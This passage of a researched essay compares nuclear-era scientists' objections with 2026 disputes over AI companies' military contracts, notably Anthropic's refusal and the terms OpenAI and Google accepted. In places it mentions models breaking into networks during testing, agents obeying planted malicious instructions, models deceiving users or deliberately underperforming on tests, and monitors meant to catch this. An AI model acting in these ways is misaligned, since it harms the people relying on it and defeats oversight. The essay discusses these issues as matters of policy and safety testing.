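The physicist James Franck chaired a committee there that included Leo Szilard, an early advocate of the bomb. The committee completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. Its members opposed a surprise attack on a Japanese city and suggested demonstrating the bomb first, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. They worried most about the arms race that would follow the war. They warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. They asked leaders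 to treat the bomb's use as "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005).

The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, decided on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck took the scientists' report to Washington on 12 June, too late to shape that decision, and the committee confirmed the decision on 21 June.

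The scientists had a formal channel to the committee, but the people in it disagreed with them. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, served as the committee's scientific panel. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recognised a duty to use the weapons to help save American lives and could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. When experts disagree, a government can follow those who support what it already plans to do.

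The disagreement was also about whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, which physics could not settle because it depended on Japanese politics. Franck's committee admitted in the preamble to the Franck Report that its members did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. Franck had no evidence comparable to the burnt circuit board that Peurifoy could show a sceptical general.

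La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* recounts that Szilard failed to persuade James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities first. The petition went through the Army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held on to it until 1 August. Truman was in Germany for a summit and apparently never saw it. He might well have ignored it anyway, since his advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration.

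Szilard and Franck could not have gone to the press without breaking wartime secrecy. The public could not read the Franck Report until early 1946, and officials removed some passages even then, according to Wikipedia's article *Franck Report*.

### The fires that planners left out

Insiders can fail even when they have good technical evidence and plenty of time. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, described such a case in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). She showed that for decades American war planners calculated the damage nuclear weapons would cause by blast but left out the damage from fire.

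A large nuclear weapon dropped on a city can start fires that merge and destroy a much larger area than the blast does. Planners left fire out of their damage estimates because they thought weather and the available fuel made it too unpredictable. They therefore underestimated the deaths and damage each bomb would cause, and may have assigned more bombs to some targets than they needed. Eden thinks the physics was no great obstacle. In her account, the Air Force had built its expertise around blast during the Second World War, when it tried to hit particular factories with high explosive. It kept funding research on blast, so blast became steadily easier to predict while fire still seemed unpredictable.

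In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues used government funding to work out a way to predict fire damage. Planners came close to adopting their method, but the government dropped it in the early 1990s. Brode's group had years to make a technical case to the military, but they had no power over the war plans and no one like Glenn to take the matter to a cabinet secretary.

| Case | Evidence | Power to block | Powerful allies | Time available | Result |
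| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety devices in new weapons | Tests on damaged parts | Yes, Peurifoy's signature | Few needed | Years | In service from 1977 |
| SRAM-A on alert | The same tests, later computer models | No | A senator, the energy secretary, Congress, the press | 16 years | Off alert in 1990 |
| Franck Report | Forecast of an arms race | No | None in time | 8 weeks before Hiroshima | No change |
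| Szilard's petition | Mainly a moral argument | No | None in time | 3 weeks before Hiroshima | No change |
| Fire damage | Physical models | No | Too few | About a decade | No change by the early 1990s |

In these cases, insiders got their way when they could block a decision themselves or reached someone who could. Peurifoy would have had little to show Glenn without good evidence, but evidence alone was not enough. Five cases cannot prove a rule, and what the insiders asked for may have mattered as much. Peurifoy's devices left the military with weapons that still worked, whereas Franck and Szilard wanted the government to hold back a new weapon in the middle of a war. Even a veto over the bomb's design would not have given them a say in that decision.

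A safety specialist in military AI could therefore expect more success in fixing a model's faults than in changing what the military uses it for. She would probably also have more success before a model is approved than after it enters service.

### Was Peurifoy a conscientious objector?

Peurifoy does not seem to have objected to nuclear weapons. He worked at Sandia for 39 years and retired as a vice president, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*. He kept the weapons' secrets and never resigned in protest. He told Schlosser that he wished he had been braver.

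In retirement he criticised expensive programmes to modernise the weapons, because he thought the existing ones needed only careful maintenance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) published a list of claims he disputed, including "Safety must be improved." He had campaigned to fix particular faults, and once the government had dealt with them, he did not think safety justified unlimited spending.

Peurifoy is better described as a committed weapons engineer with high standards. His career is evidence against the idea that a weapons programme loses its best safety people when moral objectors stay away. Dick Brodie, who wrote the plan behind the refits proposed in the late 1970s, was a retired Air Force colonel. But Cook and Narath had also chosen weapons work, and they opposed the first refits. A programme staffed by willing engineers may include someone as persistent as Peurifoy, or it may include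 only people who accept the first refusal. We cannot tell how many equally persistent engineers never applied to Sandia because they disapproved of the bomb.

The Chicago scientists had stronger moral doubts, but their aims had little to do with safety engineering. Someone with their doubts and Peurifoy's skills might still have found his job hard to accept, because making bombs less likely to explode by accident also made it easier for the Air Force to justify keeping them on alert.

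## What happened when AI companies and their staff refused

Peurifoy could delay a new bomb by refusing to sign its release, but if an AI company refuses to supply its model, the military can buy a different one. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Google gave up a drone contract in 2018, and again after Anthropic rejected its terms in 2026. A few employees also resigned because their companies had agreed to terms they opposed.

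### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven's analysis of drone video helped the military choose targets. Google's leaders at first kept the contract when staff protested in 2018, and gave it up only after several employees had resigned (Nolan, 2026).

The protest also led Google to publish AI principles in June 2018 that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons mainly meant to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

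Other companies carried on with Maven after Google's refusal, and Palantir took over much of it. Google had some of the world's best computer vision researchers, so the project may have lost skill that would have prevented errors, such as mistaking a farm lorry for a military one. But Palantir knew more about working with soldiers and intelligence analysts. Nobody seems to have published error rates from before and after the change, so we don't know whether the project became more dangerous.

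Google's promise lasted until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. The company had already been returning to Pentagon work, and in 2022 it won a share of the cloud contract that replaced the one it had given up.

Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Google's test now appears to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objected that a principle has to rule something out in advance, and that Google cannot weigh the harms of military uses it never hears about. The 2018 protests led Google to publish rules that excluded weapons for almost seven years, but the protesters had no way to stop the company from rewriting them.

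### The ultimatum to Anthropic

When the dispute began, the Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with various operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Those were roughly the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, but the company and the department disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the department to such limits in a contract.

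Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk", meaning roughly that someone could tamper with a product the military depends on. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

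Emil Michael supplied much of the reasoning in a memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change the model's guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

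Anthropic used what Hirschman called voice by asking a question, and the department treated the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic's product. This suggests that a supplier's safety staff may struggle to influence military use by asking questions.

Replacing Claude took months. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, despite Hegseth's ban, used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The 180 days ended on 2 September, but the official who told Vincent that 90% of classified work had moved expected the rest to follow by October.

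Anthropic's red lines also gave it little knowledge of what the military was doing. A company can forbid a use in its contract without having a way to detect violations. An American air strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted against Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the actions in different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the government's actions went well beyond cancelling a contract. The government had also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, though Turner says Hegseth later backed down on this. The court called the record justifying these actions "slim". On 27 August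 it set aside the designation under section 3252, a law on military purchasing.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review such decisions. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252, but held that the 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly.

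The appeals judges disagreed about what it means to "manipulate" a product. The majority thought the word covered shaping Claude to decline certain tasks, even for good reasons. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, she thought Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

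Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch", which is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot alter Claude once it is running on a classified network. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. Both points can be true, because a developer may be unable to control a model already in use but still have a great deal of control over the next version.

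The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for speaking out about AI safety. In the majority's view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

If the ruling stands, refusing will be riskier for the next company. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer might also hesitate to train a military model to decline dangerous requests if the department could call that manipulation.

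On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to predict from. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

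### What the other companies agreed to

By the start of May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies for classified networks, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI's terms are the best known because the company published some of them.

OpenAI announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its contract lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

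OpenAI says that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the department could not loosen it by changing its policy later. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive that requires testing, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" on human control, so lawyers could argue about which version applies. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. A model in the cloud could still recommend targets to an officer.

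The surveillance terms became stricter within days. The first version covered only "private information", so the military could have analysed location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. After a public backlash, Altman approached Michael to rework the deal. The new terms rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Altman told his staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

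The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still leave a loophole. An analyst who searches a huge purchased dataset for foreign targets will probably also come across data on Americans, and the department could say it had not set out to monitor them.

The draft clause asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" is harder to interpret. The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and nothing on the document it received marked it as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

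OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. The Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts, so it would still be true if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained the phrase. The 27 February contract keeps the heading under which the clause appeared, but the government blacked out the text below it. At the least, someone in the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests, but the documents do not establish whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide one.

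Google and xAI seem to have accepted looser terms. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that both had accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot service, and had removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause there but supplied ordinary ChatGPT with its usual guardrails. Google's later agreement for classified work contains language about what the military "should not" do, which Turner considers non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's terms.

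| Company | Uses allowed | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Company's checks on classified use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those its usage terms permitted | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Mass surveillance banned | A monitor whose scores Anthropic could not see |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Deliberate surveillance banned, including with purchased data | Automatic checks that OpenAI says it runs |
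| Google | Any lawful use | No binding limit, according to Turner | No binding limit, according to Turner | Not public; Turner guesses that Google sees nothing |
| xAI | Any lawful use | No limit made public | No limit made public | Not public |

Anthropic's two bans were the firmest written limits, but OpenAI may be better placed to notice a violation if its checks work as it describes. OpenAI argues that its rivals removed guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own contract protects the red lines better than Anthropic's did. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check because the section on "System Oversight" is blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the paperwork it received from Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

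OpenAI's checks also cover only requests that go to OpenAI. An officer whose request ChatGPT declines could perhaps try Grok, xAI's model. Albergotti reported that some OpenAI employees had favoured supplying the military so that Grok would not gain an advantage. Their reasoning resembles Maya's, because they hoped a more careful supplier would displace a less careful one. This works only to the extent that the military uses OpenAI's model instead of Grok, and the Pentagon now has both.

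### Was Anthropic's replacement less safe?

The Pentagon was not offering to keep Anthropic's old contract. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have lost its two bans, and Claude would have operated under terms much like those its rivals accepted. Comparing the new contracts with the old one therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's refusal weakened the limits on military AI.

The refusal did deprive the military of Anthropic's model and the company's help with it. Under their 2025 contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to brief the Pentagon on the risks of coming models and to take part in exercises with officials. One stated aim was to reduce those risks. The military therefore also lost one of four companies that were supposed to provide such advice.

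Heidy Khlaaf doubts that the advice was worth much. She told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts have had little evidence behind them and favour risks that suit the companies. She also said that firms have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, and she would prefer independent assessors. She pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, which shows that Anthropic's product could be dangerous too.

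OpenAI and Google both employ alignment researchers, so the Pentagon still had suppliers with safety specialists after it replaced Claude. There is less public evidence about xAI's alignment researchers. Showing that the change made military AI less safe would require evidence that Claude behaved better than its replacements on classified work, and only people with access to that work could test this.

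### What Google's staff tried

Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people, including Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies in the same department. He wanted Google to stop the sales. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic in February, he widened the campaign to keep Google from signing a similar military deal.

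He first looked for help outside the company. He was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade, chairs its steering committee. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association, and its interim director told the audience that members would vote on one. An almost unanimous show of hands favoured supporting Anthropic's right to do business. The members' vote never took place, and the association made no statement.

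Inside Google, Turner gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Jeff Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean and other Google and OpenAI researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract limits and a review body to oversee them, and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates seemed keen but expected a reply to take months.

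Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them, and public evidence supported his doubt. Albergotti had reported in February that Google had already accepted the clause for unclassified work.

In late April the staff tried again. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in which they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. More than 20 of the 600 or so signers were directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. News of the signed deal came out the same day, 27 April.

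The letter asked Google to reject all classified work. Turner signed it but thought this was the wrong limit, and his own terms would have allowed some military uses. Refusing all classified work would keep Google's model out of secret operations, but it would also keep Google's safety researchers from helping to monitor whatever model the military used instead.

On 5 May staff at DeepMind's British offices asked the company to recognise two unions. AFP reports that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries. Nolan (2026) describes the request as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory (*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A union would give employees a way to bargain without resigning, and could make it harder for managers to win over objectors one by one.

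### The people who left

Four people are publicly known to have resigned over these contracts, at least in part.

| Person | Job | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Led robotics and hardware at OpenAI | Too little deliberation about domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy before the Pentagon deal |
| Alex Turner | Alignment researcher at Google DeepMind | Google gave the military its models without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass profiling |
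| René Mayrhofer | Director of Android platform security at Google | The Pentagon deal, and Google's retreat from its climate goals |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer at Google DeepMind | Military contracts with the United States and Israel |

eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that Mayrhofer had been at Google for nearly ten years. According to Business Today (2026), he called his departure "unavoidable" after the Pentagon contract, but he also complained that Google had quietly dropped its carbon-neutrality goal because its AI models use so much energy. He might have stayed without the contract, but given his note, we cannot treat it as his only reason for leaving.

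Liguori stopped work the day after news of Google's deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. By then her objections had broadened. In a letter to colleagues that Biddle quotes, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil". Better contract terms would probably not have brought her back.

Turner was the only alignment researcher among the four. Mayrhofer's speciality is protecting phones from attack, which is related to AI safety but does not prepare someone to detect a deceptive model. None of the four is known to have worked on a military system, so the projects they objected to may not have lost any staff.

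The military could still lose something indirectly. Google's military customers get a version of the same Gemini models its civilian customers use, so any improvement Turner would have made to Gemini's honesty might have reached them too. His skill in reading a model's reasoning would have helped them little, because he expected Google's staff to have no access to the classified version.

Biddle contrasts Liguori with a wave of other AI researchers who have quit because they fear AI might turn against humanity. AI companies may lose more safety expertise through these departures than they have through resignations over military contracts. If so, a company's safety team could shrink for reasons unrelated to weapons, and the loss would still affect its military customers.

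Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, is the most prominent person to have left since the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes his departure as part of a wider change at the company, which wanted its AI work to move faster. His reasons are not public, though Turner is glad that he is now honouring his 2018 pledge.

### Did refusing change anything?

OpenAI's stricter surveillance terms are the clearest gain. They cover purchased data, which the first version left out. They came within days of Anthropic's refusal, while hundreds of employees and many members of the public were criticising OpenAI for taking Anthropic's place. Anthropic's exit gave the critics a shared cause, and OpenAI wanted to show that it had the same red lines. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, but the new terms are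 stricter even if the department had no plans to spy on Americans.

Whether staff protests helped at Google is less clear. The New York Times reported in March that the researchers' legal brief made some Pentagon officials, already wary because of Maven, more so. They feared that Google might sign and then back out again. Google completed its deal about two months after OpenAI, so the protests may have delayed it, but negotiations can take that long for many reasons.

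The wariness may even have led to worse terms. A supplier known for walking away has to reassure its customer, and one way to do that is to give up any right to object. There is no direct evidence that Google did this, but its contract is weaker than OpenAI's. If a reputation for refusing had given Google more bargaining power, we would expect its contract to be stronger.

Google's withdrawal from bidding for a drone contract suggests that refusal works better when a project's purpose is clear. Its ethics reviewers could see what the drones were for. When the company licenses a general-purpose model for any lawful use, reviewers have no particular weapon to object to, and Turner expects that nobody will tell them when the military uses Gemini in an attack. Maven was also a single project with an obvious purpose, which may partly explain why the 2018 protest succeeded and the campaign against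 Google's 2026 contract failed. Size may be another reason, since thousands of employees signed the 2018 letter and only about 600 signed the later one.

Fear of losing staff may influence companies even when nobody leaves. Albergotti reported that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept military use before it put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. He also thought competitors could use Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms to recruit Google's employees. We cannot tell how much concern about staff affected OpenAI's decision to keep its ordinary guardrails, but a company that expects to lose good engineers over the loosest terms has a reason to avoid them.

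The refusals did not stop the military from getting the AI it wanted. Palantir continued Maven, several companies took over Claude's classified work, and Google's contract stayed in place despite the petitions and resignations. The delays lasted months, though Google itself stayed out of weapons work for years. The projects probably still had competent staff, because the companies that stepped in were large and had safety teams, or at least could afford them.

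There is less evidence about how the replacements used that capacity. A company can employ excellent alignment researchers and still give them no access to its military model. When the Pentagon chose new suppliers in 2026, the published terms contained a good deal about lawful use and surveillance but very little about who would check the models for deception.

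## Arrangements that bring safety expertise into military work

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it promised in its published terms to have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", who could check a model for deception.

That promise is one of six arrangements that might get safety expertise into military projects even if many experts refuse to work on them. The others are part-time advice from academics, testing by separate technical bodies, short military service, a right to decline particular projects, and company panels that review contracts. Four of the six exist in some form. The exceptions are the right to decline projects, which Google DeepMind staff have asked for but not won, and the review panel, which Turner designed but Google never adopted.

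### Company researchers with security clearances

OpenAI has promised that engineers with security clearances will help the military use the models. It has also promised that safety and alignment researchers with clearances will "help improve systems over time".

Under the 27 February version of the contract, which The Intercept obtained, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military, and they can work at the commands that run combat operations. Any similar commitment about safety researchers may be in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out.

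From OpenAI's description, the checks probably work roughly like this. A military user sends a request to a model in the cloud. Classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, check it for signs that it crosses one of OpenAI's red lines. A researcher with a security clearance examines the suspicious cases and adjusts the classifiers or the model. OpenAI can end the contract if it decides that the department has broken it.

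OpenAI has described the classifiers and its right to end the contract, but it has said very little about what the researchers do. It has not published how many are involved, whether they can read a model's chain of thought, or whether any of them can stop a use they think is dangerous. Being "in the loop" could mean approving every sensitive use or reading a summary once a month.

The arrangement mainly addresses claim 3, that objectors' places stay empty or go to less skilled people. A company can offer the work to alignment researchers it already employs, who might never apply for a government job and presumably keep their company pay. The arrangement does less to address claim 4, that the missing skill would have changed outcomes, because nobody outside the company knows whether the researchers have any authority.

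They also work for the company that sells the model. A researcher who found that the model misled its users would have to tell an employer that might lose the contract over it, and secrecy rules would probably stop her from warning the public. She would also know that the Pentagon had used an Anthropic executive's question about a secret operation as evidence against the company.

In July 2025, all four companies agreed to a less demanding arrangement, exercises in which engineers and policy experts talk through an imaginary situation with officials. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI. An objector might find teaching a seminar easier to accept than a post at a military headquarters, but she wouldn't see what her students later do with the model.

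### JASON

The Pentagon has long taken advice from scientists who would not work for it full time. JASON is an independent group of about 70 scholars who study technical questions, many of them secret, for the government. Defense News (2019) traces it to a panel of outside experts that the Pentagon assembled in the 1950s.

An agency that wants advice sponsors a study. A host organisation, most recently the nonprofit MITRE, arranges the advisory group's members' travel, security paperwork, secure rooms and computers, and holds at least four meetings a year. The members study the question and send the agency a report, which it can follow or ignore.

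JASON addresses claim 3 by letting the Pentagon consult people it could never hire. It may also reduce the number of refusals (claim 1), because a physicist who would not build a weapon might agree to judge whether it would work, especially if she doubts it.

In 1967 conscience seems to have drawn some JASON members further into military work. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that they were alarmed by war games suggesting nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam. A senior officer had also remarked, within a member's hearing, that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Four members then wrote a secret study arguing that using nuclear weapons there would do the United States more harm than good. The United States never used them, but it might well not have done so even without the study. Still, if the members had refused all military work, none of them would have heard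 the officer's remark.

In 1966 JASON also proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and supplies moving into South Vietnam, partly because some members hoped it would replace the bombing of North Vietnam. But the Air Force used the sensors to find targets in Laos, and the bombing of the North continued for two more years. Forge's warning that designers cannot control later uses of their work applies to advisers too.

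JASON has also advised on AI, warning the Pentagon in January 2017 that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, were still immature in areas such as reliability and accountability. Three months later the Pentagon started Project Maven, which relied on such networks, and JASON had no power to make it fix these weaknesses first.

Its advice has sometimes been more influential. Defense News, drawing on a 2006 book about the group, credits it with a major role in pushing for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate never approved it.

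JASON relies on the Pentagon, which it advises, for much of its money. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with the group. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that members of Congress from both parties objected that the government would lose "sober and sound advice", and that the National Nuclear Security Administration kept the group going for a year. That December, FAS (2019) reported that Congress had directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON.

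In May 2026 the Pentagon was looking for organisations interested in running JASON after MITRE's contract expired on 27 August, according to a notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The notice is good evidence that the department meant to keep JASON, but it was not a contract award and does not establish that the group's work continued after August.

JASON would be poorly suited to monitoring a model in daily use, because the panel meets only a few times a year and cannot review suspicious cases as they arrive. It could review how the Pentagon looks for deception in its models, but someone in government would have to sponsor that study, and officials who don't want to know the results can choose not to sponsor it.

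### Separate technical bodies

The Pentagon wanted "unbiased research", so it planned to let only university-affiliated research centres and federally funded research and development centres compete to run JASON. A federally funded centre is a private organisation, often run by a nonprofit or a university, that works almost entirely for the government. It generally cannot compete with companies for ordinary contracts, so it has little reason to favour one supplier, and companies can share their secrets with it.

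These centres have permanent staff, many with clearances, who can follow a secret system for years. They help with claim 3 by supplying the Pentagon with experts who are not on the civil service pay scale. They help less with claim 4, because the Pentagon decides what to do with their findings and can stop paying for them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs such centres, lost its work for DOT&E when Hegseth ended contractor support. Someone who refuses to work for the Pentagon would probably also refuse to work for a centre that depends on its money.

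The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is further from the military. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Companies give its staff access to a model, sometimes before release, and the staff test it for dangerous abilities and report the results to the company and other agencies. In much of their national security testing, they check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon.

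In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. This result is useful to a military choosing a model, since an enemy might plant such instructions in documents the model reads. But a model that resists an enemy's instructions could still mislead the officer using it.

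The Commerce Department assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so CAISI's results may describe a public model better than the version the military uses. Claude Gov and ordinary Claude, for example, have different monitors. If a developer trains the military version to refuse fewer requests, someone has to test that version again.

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government and also studies alignment, including how to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it planned for the institute to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

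An alignment researcher who objects to weapons might find this the easiest way to help. She could develop and publish a better test for deception in commercial models, which military testers could then use without her. Forge might object that she was still making weapons more dependable, but she would be no more involved than the many other researchers whose published work the military can read.

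Testing of this kind addresses claim 3, because a military project can draw on a person's skill even if that person does not work on it. But testing does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. Neither government gave its institute the power to block a model when setting it up, and the companies agreed to testing voluntarily.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army began recruiting technology executives into a reserve unit called Detachment 201. Selected executives become lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take more than ten years to reach. The Army has cut the time needed to join from more than 18 months to about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Members keep their civilian jobs and advise senior leaders part time.

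The unit's members have to serve at least 112 hours a year and can do some of it remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The unit had seven members by June 2026, so their combined minimum was 784 hours a year, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

The Army does not describe any of the seven as a safety specialist. Four are chief technology officers, at Palantir, Meta, Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures. Two are former OpenAI executives, and the seventh co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory. Bob McGrew used to lead research at OpenAI, so he may well know a lot about how models fail. But the programme is for executives, so most alignment researchers would not qualify.

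Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described the first members' work in an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). They helped place software developers with combat units, looked for ways to speed up munitions production, and worked on adapting self-driving car technology for flying and seagoing robots. The robot work could have involved safety, since preventing collisions is a large part of building a self-driving car, but the Army has published few details.

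Most of the criticism has been about money. Palantir has an $823 million Army contract, and its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, reportedly holds stock and options worth more than $200 million. A campaign group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest law.

The Army's rules may have become stricter since the unit began, or the Army may only have explained them better. In June 2025, *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that members would not have to step aside from the department's business dealings, though a spokesman said they would not make purchasing decisions. A year later, another spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must step aside from anything that affects their financial interests. They must also disclose their finances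 confidentially, lawyers review each of their tasks, and the law bars them from choosing suppliers.

Rules like these can keep members away from the subjects they know best. Miller said Sankar could not deal with "any program AI" as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. A safety researcher from Google would have the same problem, because she could not fairly judge Google's model, and a harsh report on a rival's might win Google business. A professor, or someone who had left the industry and sold her shares, would have fewer conflicts.

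Short service could in principle help with claim 3, since it asks for a few weeks a year instead of a career. But it would put off many objectors, because members wear a uniform and, as Miller stressed, the Army can deploy them and they might get shot at. He thought soldiers respond differently to an adviser in uniform, which could give members more influence than a civilian consultant has, though they still only advise.

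### Declining a project without leaving

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff asked for a way to stay at the company without doing military work. Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics, according to Fortune (2026).

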